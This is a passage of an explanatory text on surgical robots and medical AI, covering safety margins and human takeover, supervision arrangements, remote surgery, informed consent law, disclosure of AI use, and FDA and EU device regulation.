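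It is hard to stay attentive when the robot rarely needs help. The surgeon typically sits at a console 2 to 5 metres from the patient, and *Medicolegal aspects* warns that a surgeon concentrating on the screen may be slow to react when the anaesthetic team reports that the patient is deteriorating. An open console, which doesn't enclose the surgeon's head, may help. Bedside assistants can also lose focus during a long operation.

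Briefings in the middle of an operation may help staff supervise a robot. *Feeling better informed* reports that staff felt better informed and more confident to speak up after their hospital introduced these briefings. The study compared staff before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. Feeling informed also doesn't prove that a team would catch a robot's mistake sooner. Hospitals can also limit how long the robot works before the next pause.

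### Stopping in time

Suppose the robot heads towards the bile duct at 5 mm a second, and 1.2 seconds pass before the surgeon notices the mistake, reacts and brings the instrument to a halt. It travels 6 mm in that time. If the registration could also be wrong by 2 mm, the planned path has to stay more than 8 mm from the duct:

safety margin > speed × response time + alignment error

The 1.2 seconds is an assumption, because good measurements of surgeons taking over from autonomous robots are hard to find. A hospital could time its own surgeons by adding unannounced errors to a simulated operation. The table shows how much the margin depends on the circumstances.

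| Situation | Time until the instrument stops | Distance travelled | Margin must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon in the room, watching closely | 1.2 seconds | 6 mm | 8 mm |
| Same surgeon, robot slowed to 1 mm a second | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Remote surgeon, with 0.3 seconds of extra delay | 1.5 seconds | 7.5 mm | 9.5 mm |
| Surgeon in the room, looking away for the first 2 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 16 mm | 18 mm |

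If the tissue could also move 3 mm towards the instrument, each margin grows by 3 mm.

The same formula gives the highest safe speed. If the planned cut is 4 mm from the duct and the alignment error is 2 mm, the robot has to move slower than (4 − 2) ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 mm a second. If the alignment error is 4 mm, no speed is safe, because the instrument may already be touching the duct when the surgeon thinks it is 4 mm away. A wide margin can also keep the robot from removing its target. When a tumour lies 5 mm from a nerve, an 8 mm margin would leave it in place, so the surgeon has to slow the robot down or remove the tumour by hand.

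Software can react much faster than a person. If it stops the instrument within a hundredth of a second, the instrument travels only 0.05 mm. The software should therefore stop the instrument automatically for every danger it can detect, leaving the surgeon to catch the ones it can't, such as a boundary in the wrong place or a clip on the wrong tube.

The safest way to stop a robot depends on the step it is performing. If it freezes with a needle in tissue, the needle could tear the tissue as the patient breathes, but if its grasper opens when it stops, it could release a bleeding vessel. Developers have to choose a safe response for each step, and the team needs to know what the robot will do. It would be sensible to let anyone in the room stop the robot but only the surgeon restart it.

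### Taking over and converting

Taking over from the robot can be dangerous if the surgeon's hand controls don't match the position of the instruments. The instruments could jerk when the surgeon starts to move, so the robot should hold still until the two are aligned.

People can also be wrong about who is in control. A surgeon might pause the robot to move some tissue, thinking the pause has ended the automatic sequence, and the robot might then resume. Or a surgeon might override a protected zone to reach a bleeding vessel and later assume that the zone is active again. A permanent display of who is in control and which zones are active would reduce this confusion. A spoken handover, in which the surgeon says "I have control" and a colleague repeats it, would also help. *Medicolegal aspects* recommends this kind of confirmation, which comes from aviation, and lists system malfunctions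 and emergency conversions among the moments when communication in robotic surgery breaks down.

Converting to a manual operation depends on the staff beside the patient. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, calls the bedside assistant indispensable during bleeding, instrument failure and emergency access. The assistant may have to control the bleeding while others move the robot's arms away and the surgeon leaves the console and puts on sterile clothing. It is uncertain how qualified the assistant has to be, and the review cites a 2026 search that found only three studies comparing physicians with other staff in the role. Teams should rehearse conversion even if they rarely expect to need it, because the patient still needs the operation after surgeons abandon the robot, as happened in ROBODOC's hip trial.

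### Three degrees of supervision

A surgeon can control the robot continuously, approve each step, or approve the whole plan and supervise with the power to stop the robot. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes a machine's autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The table uses these functions to compare the three arrangements.

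| | Continuous control | Approval at each step | Supervision with power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates the options | Surgeon | Robot | Robot, surgeon or both |
| Who selects | Surgeon, throughout | Surgeon, before each step | Surgeon, once for the whole plan |
| Who executes | Surgeon, within limits set in the robot | Robot | Robot |
| Who monitors | Surgeon | Surgeon and robot | Surgeon and robot |
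| Best suited to | Cutting near a vessel | Suturing | Bone milling |

Dental surgeons already use more than one of these arrangements. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, with some implant robots the clinician holds the drill throughout while the robot steadies it and restricts its movement. Other robots follow the plan and drill on their own under continuous supervision. Some of these robots need the clinician to position the arm in the mouth first, while others reach the site by themselves.

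Bone milling suits supervision because the surgeon can approve the exact shape of the cavity in advance and the bone won't deform in the meantime. The surrounding muscles and nerves do move, however, so someone has to hold them out of the way and be ready to stop the robot.

Each stitch changes the tissue, so a plan for the whole row becomes less reliable as the robot works through it. A surgeon can often remove and replace a bad stitch, so they probably don't need to control the robot continuously, but STAR missed often enough on its first attempts in live pigs to justify requiring approval before each stitch. A robot with a much better record could work with less frequent approval.

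Continuous control by the surgeon is the best choice for cutting near a vessel, with a protected zone as a backup. The vessel may be only a few millimetres away, which leaves the surgeon little time to take over from the robot, as the takeover example shows. However, surgeons also cut vessels by accident, and a robot might eventually do so less often. If a large enough trial showed that, it would be safer to have the robot make each cut after the surgeon approves it.

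### When the surgeon is somewhere else

In remote surgery, the surgeon controls or supervises the robot over a network. King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026) mentions the first fully remote robotic procedure in the UK, in which Prokar Dasgupta operated from the London Clinic on a patient in Gibraltar.

Some delay is unavoidable. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal needs at least 0.02 seconds each way to cover the 4,000 km between the two centres in the eye injection described earlier. Processing the video and routing the data add to the delay. The delay in both directions adds to the stopping time, because the surgeon sees the mistake late and the command to stop then arrives late. If an instrument is moving at 5 mm a second, it travels another half a millimetre for each extra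 tenth of a second. A surgeon can allow for a steady delay more easily than for one that keeps changing.

Autonomy could partly solve the problem of network delay. A robot that adjusts its own movements on site doesn't have to wait for the network, whereas a surgeon steering it from far away feels the delay in every movement. But autonomy gives a distant supervisor less chance to stop a mistake. If the connection fails, the supervisor has no control, so the robot needs to stop or withdraw safely without a command. Staff at the bedside need a stop button that works without the network, and someone there has to be able to finish the operation.

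In July 2026, a Society for Robotic Surgery meeting agenda, *Regulatory Boundaries and Emerging Frameworks in Robotic, Incisionless, and Distributed Surgery* (2026), still listed delay, connectivity, cybersecurity and "fail-safe transition" as open questions.

### What the technical standards cover

The main technical standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment (IEC, 2019). In IEC's medical standards, basic safety means freedom from unacceptable physical hazards, such as electric shock or crushing. Essential performance covers clinical functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. For the gallbladder robot, these functions would presumably include stopping on command and keeping instruments out of protected zones. The standard also covers the conditions under which the equipment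 interacts and connects with other devices.

IEC TR 60601-4-1 gives manufacturers guidance on how to describe and assess a machine's autonomy, but it doesn't require them to leave any of the four functions to a surgeon.

According to the standard's introduction, quoted by the German standards body DIN (2022), the scientific foundation of safe use "is still being expanded". IEC amended the standard in 2023, and a draft of a new version, IEC (2026), is open for comment. *Evolving surgical teams* describes the standard as a promising step but calls for further work, because the industry still treats most soft-tissue robots as ordinary electrical equipment that can't act alone. Compliance concerns the machine, but a robot that halts promptly every time someone presses the button can still injure a patient if the surgeon presses it too late, so the hospital has to test the team as well.

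### The proposals of 2026

*Evolving surgical teams* (May 2026), by Dasgupta, Alejandro Granados and colleagues at King's College London, proposes how surgeons should work with more capable machines. AI would generate several options for the next step, each with a probability of a good outcome and a confidence interval. The surgeon would select one, modify it if necessary and carry it out. The rest of the team would then receive their instructions. Surgeons could also choose which steps to delegate, and the robot would return control to them when its uncertainty was high.

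The King's group wants each member of the team to receive different information according to their role. In *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* (2026), Dasgupta says this is necessary to maintain a clear chain of authority. The concern is reasonable, since debating the AI's advice during a severe bleed could dangerously delay treatment.

Other parts of the proposal are less convincing. Somebody has to define a "good outcome", and if the definition covers only bleeding and complications on the day, the AI may favour an option that leaves cancer behind. Handing back control works only if the software's confidence is low when it is wrong, but after a bad registration its confidence could be high for the wrong place. When it does hand back control, the surgeon has to take over the hardest part of the operation with little time to prepare. The King's group also cites evidence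 that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions. A list of options might therefore lead to worse choices than the surgeon or the software would make alone, and only a trial could rule that out.

Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University wrote a commentary on the proposals. According to the journal's summary, published alongside *Evolving surgical teams*, he calls for shared situational awareness between people and robots, clear communication of clinical intent, and patient-specific models that keep the robot within protective boundaries. This is compatible with the views of the King's group, which also wants surgeons in charge and robots that understand their surroundings. But Taylor relies more on what the whole team knows and on physical limits to the robot's movement, while the King's group relies more on the surgeon's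 authority.

The two approaches could conflict over what the bedside team sees. An assistant who doesn't know the robot's next movement can't warn the surgeon that it is wrong. The King's group partly recognises this, since it also wants AI to help other staff speak up, and it warns that surgeons who ignore colleagues' concerns can cause catastrophes. A workable compromise would show everyone the robot's next movement, its protected zones and who is in control, but show the ranked options only to the surgeon.

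In a second commentary, Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health argue that surgeons must still be able to develop the judgement needed to oversee autonomous systems. The King's group agrees that surgeons have to maintain their manual skills. That will become harder as robots do more of the work, because a surgeon who mostly supervises gets little practice at the operation they would have to finish by hand. Simulation can provide some of that practice. Hospitals could also reserve some real operations for manual surgery, but if the robot turns out to be safer, those patients would face a higher risk so that their surgeon could stay in practice.

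## Obtaining consent and respecting refusal

If a hospital has surgeons do some operations by hand to stay in practice, the patients have to consent to any extra risk as well as to the rest of the operation. Neither an accurate scan nor a surgeon's approval of a robot's plan replaces the patient's consent.

Consent is valid only if the patient has capacity, which is the ability to make the particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, this depends on whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. The patient also needs information about the treatment, its risks and the alternatives. The choice must be voluntary, so a doctor may recommend surgery but may not pressure the patient into it. Consent covers only the procedures, and changes to them, that the patient has authorised,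 so agreeing to a prostate biopsy does not authorise removal of the prostate.

A surgeon who operates without consent, or beyond its scope, usually commits battery, and the patient can win in court even if the operation did no harm. A doctor who gets consent but explains too little is usually liable only for negligence. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) writes that an American patient must then prove that the doctor failed to disclose a risk, that the harm occurred, and that a proper warning would have changed the decision. The man described earlier, whose surgeon never mentioned regular check-ups, would therefore probably have no claim if he recovered without side effects.

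### What a doctor has to tell

American states are about evenly split on what a doctor must disclose. Some require what a reasonable doctor would customarily say, while others require what a reasonable patient would consider material to the decision.

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) is the leading American case for the patient's test. A 19-year-old with back pain had an operation that carried a risk of paralysis of about 1%. His surgeon did not mention this risk, and told the patient's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The young man was paralysed from the waist down soon afterwards, although he had also fallen from his hospital bed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected medical custom as the standard for what the surgeon should have told him. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance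 to it.

British law reached a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case about childbirth. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, both because serious injury to the baby was much rarer and because the obstetrician believed women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left the baby with cerebral palsy. Both doctors withheld information partly because they thought it might change the patient's mind, which is a good reason to consider it material.

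The British test goes further by also requiring doctors to disclose any risk that they know, or should know, this particular patient would care about. A violinist, for example, may worry about a slight chance of a numb finger that most patients would ignore. The court in the American case also asked whether a warning would have changed a prudent person's decision, so a patient with sincere but unusual values could lose.

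The UK Supreme Court added that the materiality of a risk cannot be reduced to percentages, and that doctors do not fulfil their duty merely by giving patients a mass of technical detail or obtaining a signature. Software that lists every risk above 1% would therefore not be enough. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, but must then discuss all of those with the patient. If an AI system ranks surgery and radiotherapy but leaves out monitoring, the doctor has to notice the omission.

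### Whether doctors have to disclose AI

Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, imagines a doctor who advises removing a man's prostate because an AI system recommended surgery over monitoring. She explains the operation and its risks but does not mention the software. Cohen concludes that she has probably not broken American informed consent law. Sara Gerke, another law professor, reached much the same conclusion in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), though she noted that there is little case law. Supporters of a duty to disclose therefore have to argue from older cases on other matters.

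The simplest argument for telling patients about the use of AI is that it can add a material risk, for example if the software is poorly tested or misses more disease in patients like them. *Race in the Machine*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that people of colour should know when a technology that probably encodes past inequities is managing their care. Cohen sees some role for such warnings but points out that doctors often can't give them. Doctors who used one care-management algorithm, for instance, could not have disclosed its racial bias before researchers discovered it.

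A second argument treats the AI as a different operator. In a 1983 New Jersey case, a patient had chosen his urologist, but two colleagues operated instead, and the court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. In 2017 Oklahoma's highest court required surgeons to obtain consent before a non-doctor performs significant parts of an operation and so raises the risk of injury. The comparison with AI is weak when a doctor treats software as one source of advice among several, and stronger when the doctor adopts its answer automatically. It is strongest for a robot that cuts or sews by itself, because a patient who chose a surgeon would reasonably expect that surgeon to do the cutting.

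California's Supreme Court held in 1990 that doctors must disclose personal interests, including economic ones, that may affect their judgement. This rule would cover a doctor who earned money each time she followed an AI's advice. It would not have helped patients whose doctors saw Practice Fusion's opioid alert, because those doctors did not know that a drug maker had paid for it, and only the vendor could have disclosed the payment.

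However, doctors rely on lectures, journal articles and memories of past patients without listing them to patients. They also prescribed aspirin long before anyone could explain how it works. Cohen argues that good evidence that a tool works justifies relying on it, whether or not the doctor can explain it. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors do not usually discuss older decision aids, such as automatic electrocardiogram readers, with patients, even though these affect treatment.

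Notices may also achieve very little. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, observe that patients rarely read or understand long forms. They also criticise "front-door consent", in which a patient must accept a hospital's general terms or go without care. A hospital could use such a form to shift responsibility for a badly tested product onto people who cannot test it. A warning might also scare patients away from advice that would have helped them.

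Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) rejects the comparison between AI and a journal article. An AI can give an opinion on the individual patient, which a journal article does not. The experiments on automation bias support the objection, because an AI's wrong suggestions on mammograms led many radiologists to give wrong answers.

Most of these writers favour telling patients about some uses of AI without listing every tool. Cohen would require disclosure when a hospital's policy or an insurer's rules limit the doctor's freedom to disregard the AI, or when the doctor has no good reason to believe its advice is right. Mello and colleagues would consider how much harm an error could do and whether the patient could act on the information. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*,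 draw on shared decision-making, and Gerke calls for "proportionate transparency".

Under these proposals, a doctor would not have to describe software that sharpens an image. But before a robot performs part of an operation by itself, the doctor would have reason to discuss with the patient which steps it performs, how well researchers have tested it and how often surgeons have to take over. A doctor should also answer truthfully if a patient asks about AI, since lying could create liability even where silence would not. The man in Cohen's example, however, needs to hear about monitoring far more than about the software.

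### What patients say they want

A Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults (2023) found that 60% would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, patients generally want to know if AI influences their care, but Mello and colleagues warn that telling them about every tool could overwhelm them and erode their trust.

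Cohen cites a 2017 survey that asked more than 11,000 people in several countries whether they would let a robot operate on them instead of a doctor if studies showed that the robot did better. For major surgery, 69% of Nigerian respondents were willing. Among British respondents, 27% were willing and 58% were unwilling. Many people evidently care who operates even when told to assume a better result. However, the survey is old and asked about robots replacing surgeons, not about software advising them.

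Patients may want to know that AI was used even if knowing wouldn't change their decision. Researchers could measure whether it changes decisions by giving people the same medical recommendation, mentioning AI to a random half, and comparing how many in each half accept. Cohen suggests an experiment of this kind but expects the answers to change as AI becomes more familiar. Judges would still have to decide which reactions are reasonable.

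### What the law requires now

Some legislatures have required disclosure of AI use without waiting for the courts. In Texas, SB 1188 has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's records, and to review the AI's output. Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has also required disclosure when providers use AI in relation to a health service or treatment. Providers must disclose this by the date that care begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Neither law requires doctors to explain how accurate the software is, so a provider could probably comply by giving patients a short notice with very little information.

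California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is narrower and applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write or speak messages about a patient's clinical information. The clinic must say in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. It does not need to include this notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover software that marks a scan for a radiologist.

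In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The article does not apply if a radiologist genuinely reads the scan. Even a fully automated decision based on health data can be lawful if there are suitable safeguards and either the patient explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. That case was about a loan, but the same reasoning might apply to a cancer score that doctors almost always follow.

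None of these laws gives patients a general right to care without AI. A patient can refuse any test or operation that the software recommends, seek a second opinion or choose another surgeon, but the hospital doesn't have to read a scan without AI. Illinois has had a narrow exception since August 2025, requiring therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to help with sessions they record or transcribe.

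Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. They pointed to bias, opacity, the doctor's role in helping patients act on their own values, and reasonable worries about AI's effect on society. Cohen replies, in effect, that no patient can demand an outdated test once a better one has replaced it. That is persuasive if the AI produces better outcomes, but very few authorised devices have been shown to do so. Until they have, hospitals should honour a refusal where they can. If radiologists already hold sessions without AI to maintain their skills, those sessions could include the scans of patients who refuse AI.

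### A mass found during a hernia repair

Suppose a 58-year-old man consents to a robot-assisted repair of a groin hernia. While the camera is in his abdomen, the system marks a mass on his small bowel and recommends removing the affected section. The surgeon agrees that it could be a tumour. The man is already asleep, and removing the mass now could spare him a second anaesthetic.

The surgeon's agreement matters because the mark alone may be weak evidence of a tumour. If one in 200 hernia patients had such a tumour, and a system had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, only about 8% of the patients it flagged would have one.

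Even a correct finding doesn't extend a patient's consent to a different operation. In *Mohr v. Williams* (Minnesota Supreme Court, 1905), a woman agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found her left ear in worse condition and operated on that one instead. Her family doctor was present and agreed with the diagnosis, and the surgeon operated skilfully. The court held that consent authorises an operation "to the extent of the consent given, but no further", and that without consent or an emergency, the operation was battery. The surgeon's good faith and any benefit to the patient could reduce her damages but did not make the operation lawful.

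The court recognised an exception for a surgeon who, during an authorised operation, discovers an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health if left untreated. The hernia surgeon has a slightly better case than the ear surgeon, who found the disease in a separate examination. But a mass that is causing no immediate trouble can usually wait a few hours until the man can decide. The later cases narrow the exception to patients who urgently need treatment and can't make a decision.

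| What the surgeon finds | What may be done at once | What has to wait for the man |
|---|---|---|
| A mass that poses no immediate danger | Inspect it with the camera, save images, ask a colleague, and finish the hernia repair if that is still safe | A biopsy, removal or further scans |
| A mass that is bleeding dangerously | Stop the bleeding, removing that section of bowel if nothing less will work | Any wider cancer surgery |
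| A section of bowel that has died inside the hernia | Remove the dead section, because leaving it could kill him | Any treatment of a separate mass |

The surgeon may also do less than the man agreed to. If mesh for the hernia would complicate a later cancer operation, the surgeon can leave it out and explain why afterwards. The man's wife, sitting in the waiting room, can't authorise the removal simply because she is his wife, at least under English law. In *Mohr*, the family doctor's presence did not settle whether the patient had consented.

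In an emergency, a surgeon may act when the patient's wishes are unknown, but must still respect a refusal. If a patient has validly refused blood transfusions, the surgeon has to control the bleeding without one. In England and Wales, an advance refusal of life-saving treatment is binding if it applies to the situation, is written, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if life is at risk.

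Waiting can mean a second operation that the surgeon could have avoided. Some patients would be annoyed by this, and a second anaesthetic carries its own risks. It is therefore better to ask patients beforehand what they would want if something unexpected turned up. The standard NHS consent form in England lets patients list procedures that they don't want carried out without further discussion. It allows procedures not described on the form only if they are necessary to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm.

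### A consent check in software

A paper form can't stop software from adding a biopsy to a plan. A hospital could instead record the limits of a patient's consent in a form that the planning software can read. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, already includes a format for consent, although hospitals mostly use it for permission to share data. For the man with the hernia, the record might look like this:

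| Procedure | Status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hernia repair with mesh | Permitted | The surgeon approves each stitch that the robot places |
| Switch to open surgery | Permitted | Only if keyhole surgery becomes unsafe |
| Biopsy of an unexpected finding | Ask first | None |
| Removal of bowel | Ask first | Emergency exception applies |
| Blood transfusion | Refused | Applies even if his life is at risk |

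Let S be the set of steps in a proposed plan, P the steps that the patient has permitted and R the steps that he has refused. The plan can go ahead without a new conversation only if every step is permitted and none is refused:

S ⊆ P and S ∩ R = ∅

The second condition matters when a broad permission conflicts with a specific refusal. A patient might permit "hernia repair", which normally includes mesh, but refuse mesh. If the record doesn't mention a step, the software should treat it as unauthorised. So if a plan added a bowel resection to the man's hernia repair, the software would block it before the surgeon could approve it with one tap. The software should also check for changes in how the robot works. If a patient agreed to a robot under the surgeon's continuous control, and an update now lets it sew by itself, someone has to talk to the patient again.

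The same check would be useful long before surgery. If a man declined a prostate biopsy last month, the booking system shouldn't schedule one just because his latest scan scored above the action threshold. A clinician can still tell him that his risk has risen and ask whether he has changed his mind.

In an emergency, the surgeon must be able to override a block on an unlisted procedure immediately, giving the reason aloud and completing the record later. The software should never prevent anyone from stopping the robot or controlling bleeding by hand. A recorded refusal should be harder to override than a missing permission. The screen should show the refusal's exact wording and conditions, and the team should override it only if they have good reason to think it is invalid or doesn't apply.

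If extending the procedure can wait, the surgeon needs to discuss it with the patient in a new conversation once the anaesthetic has worn off. The surgeon should explain what the team found, how certain they are, the options and what would happen if the patient did nothing. They should also mention that the software detected the mass first, as the patient may want to know whether anyone confirmed it independently. A clinician then updates the record.

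The check can fail if a clinician chooses a procedure code that is too broad, or if a language model misreads "no biopsy unless it looks like cancer" as "no biopsy". The patient should therefore see and correct the entries before surgery. The software also can't detect whether the patient understood them, so it could approve a procedure that he would have refused if his doctor had explained it properly.

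### Recommendations that reflect a patient's values

A plan can be authorised and still not suit the patient. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this problem in *Computer knows best?* (2019), using the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. Ranking treatments requires a value judgement about which outcome matters most, such as living as long as possible. A patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid severe side effects might therefore see the treatments in the wrong order, with nothing on the screen to show that the order depends on that judgement. McDougall wanted designers to make such systems "value-flexible", so that each patient's priorities shape the ranking.

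Ezio Di Nucci replied the same year that she had confused advice with decision-making, and that machine learning could make care more personal. He is right that a doctor and patient can reject a ranking, but clinicians often follow AI advice even when it is wrong, so the order of a list can affect what patients receive. Software could also personalise a prediction but not the goal of treatment. For example, it might estimate one man's chance of incontinence very accurately without taking into account how much he would mind it.

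In the earlier example of two treatments, the better option depended on how bad a lasting side effect would be for the patient. Software could let the patient adjust how much the side effect counts and see how the recommendation changes. Cohen describes a similar idea, where a doctor and patient alter the inputs together to see how easily the advice changes. This approach would be most useful for serious decisions between close alternatives, because the conversation takes time that many clinics don't have.

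Cohen cites evidence that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, so a slider could make patients trust bad software more. A doctor could ask whether the patient would accept a large chance of lasting incontinence for a small gain in survival, instead of asking for a number. If the recommendation changes with every small adjustment, the doctor should tell the patient that the options are close.

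### Predicting the wishes of someone who can't decide

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but relatives often get it wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 studies and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68% of the time.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys of many people's treatment preferences to estimate what someone with the patient's characteristics would choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model that would be trained on the patient's own writing and past decisions. Cohen mentions an earlier suggestion to combine health records with social media.

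Supporters argue that doctors trying to follow a patient's wishes should use the most accurate guide to them. A prediction could also relieve relatives who feel they alone are deciding whether someone lives. Critics reply that respecting people means more than guessing their choices correctly. A program might correctly predict from a woman's age and postcode that she would refuse a ventilator, even though her own reasons are religious. Some patients would also rather have their family decide, even if the family might guess wrong.

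Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator and 30 would want one. A program that predicts refusal for everybody is right 70% of the time, slightly better than the relatives in the pooled studies, but it is wrong about all 30 patients who want a ventilator. Developers would need to report errors in each direction separately, because letting a patient die who wanted a ventilator is a very different mistake from ventilating one who would have refused.

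It is also hard to know whether a prediction of a patient's wishes is right. Researchers can compare it with questionnaire answers, but healthy people imagining an illness may answer differently from people who have it. Past treatment choices are no better a guide to a patient's values if the patient never heard about the alternatives. A hospital or insurer that saves money when patients decline care should not control the predictor.

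Such software is easiest to justify as one more piece of evidence for a relative who knows the patient and is free to disagree with it. It should never override an advance refusal, or replace a conversation with the patient when the decision can wait. The man with the mass on his bowel will be awake in a few hours, so his surgeon doesn't need to predict his answer.

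## Meeting the regulators' rules on approval and human control

The company that makes the software or robot must follow different rules from the consent law that binds the treating doctor. Most of these rules apply long before the product reaches a hospital. The company has to find out whether the product is legally a medical device, what evidence the regulator needs, how much control a human must keep and how the product may change once it is on sale.

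### Is the product a medical device?

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

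1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

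The guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to judge when the FDA is likely to act. The table shows how it applies to six kinds of product.

| Product | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks areas on a prostate scan | Device | It analyses an image (criterion 1) |
| An alert that calls for immediate treatment of sepsis | Device | The clinician has too little time to check it (criterion 4) |
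| A tool that lists treatment options for heart failure and shows the guidelines behind them | Exempt | It meets all four criteria |
| A tool that directs people with chronic back pain to either conservative care or a spine surgeon | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | It gives a single recommendation (criterion 3), which the FDA now tolerates in some cases |
| A chatbot that tells patients whether they need a doctor | Device, though the FDA leaves some low-risk patient apps alone | Patients are not health professionals (criterion 3) |
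| A surgical robot | Device | It treats the patient |

The first criterion depends on the type of data the software uses, regardless of how serious its advice is. The FDA's category of medical information includes a radiologist's written finding, a single laboratory result and even a summary of the marks made by an authorised detection program. A second program could therefore read the radiologist's report and the PSA result, list a biopsy among the possible next steps, and be exempt from FDA review, even though the FDA had reviewed the program that marked the scan.

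The exemption also covers some software that prevents needless care. One of the FDA's examples is software that alerts a doctor to a redundant test order and recommends cancelling it.

### What changed in January 2026

Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third criterion. The FDA still interprets the criterion that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

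One of its examples, the back pain tool, is worrying. Many people with chronic back pain could reasonably choose either to see a surgeon or to continue with physiotherapy, so a claim that only one option is appropriate may hide a judgement about what the patient should value. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will decide whether only one option is appropriate. However, a referral only leads to a conversation with a surgeon, who can advise against operating.

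The FDA also changed which criterion it says software for urgent decisions fails. It used to be the third and is now the fourth, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency's overall approach is the same and that it still has not defined "time critical". The examples give some idea of what the term means. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events can avoid the device rules, while a tool that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

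Lawyers have given conflicting accounts of how the FDA's guidance treats automation bias. The FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and urgency from the third criterion, but the guidance still covers both under the fourth. There the agency says it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, and that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA removed the discussion, which would let more software escape regulation. A developer who relied on that summary might wrongly conclude that an urgent alert was exempt.

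The fourth criterion also has a weakness, because it concerns whether professionals can review the basis for the advice, and those who can may not do so. The FDA recommends that developers describe their method, data and validation results in plain language, and adds that some may need to test whether users understand these descriptions. But Chanda and colleagues' experiment with citations suggested that showing the basis for bad advice can make it more persuasive.

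European device law has no equivalent exemption. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. The heart failure tool that is exempt in the United States would therefore probably be a device in the EU.

### What evidence the regulator needs

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. It lets companies sell most class I devices without a review. Most class II devices go through the 510(k) pathway, where the company has to show that its device is equivalent to an existing product. Class III devices need premarket approval, where the company has to show that the product itself is safe and effective. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo pathway.

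Under the FDA's 510(k) pathway, a company can seek clearance for a new product using the same proxy measure as an earlier one. If the FDA cleared a prostate program because it found cancers that biopsies confirmed, the maker of the next program can use that measure too. Neither company has to show that its program helps men live longer or better.

The EU has four classes for medical devices. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could lead to death or an irreversible decline. Prostate scan software would probably be in class IIb at least, because the areas it marks can lead to an operation. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence.

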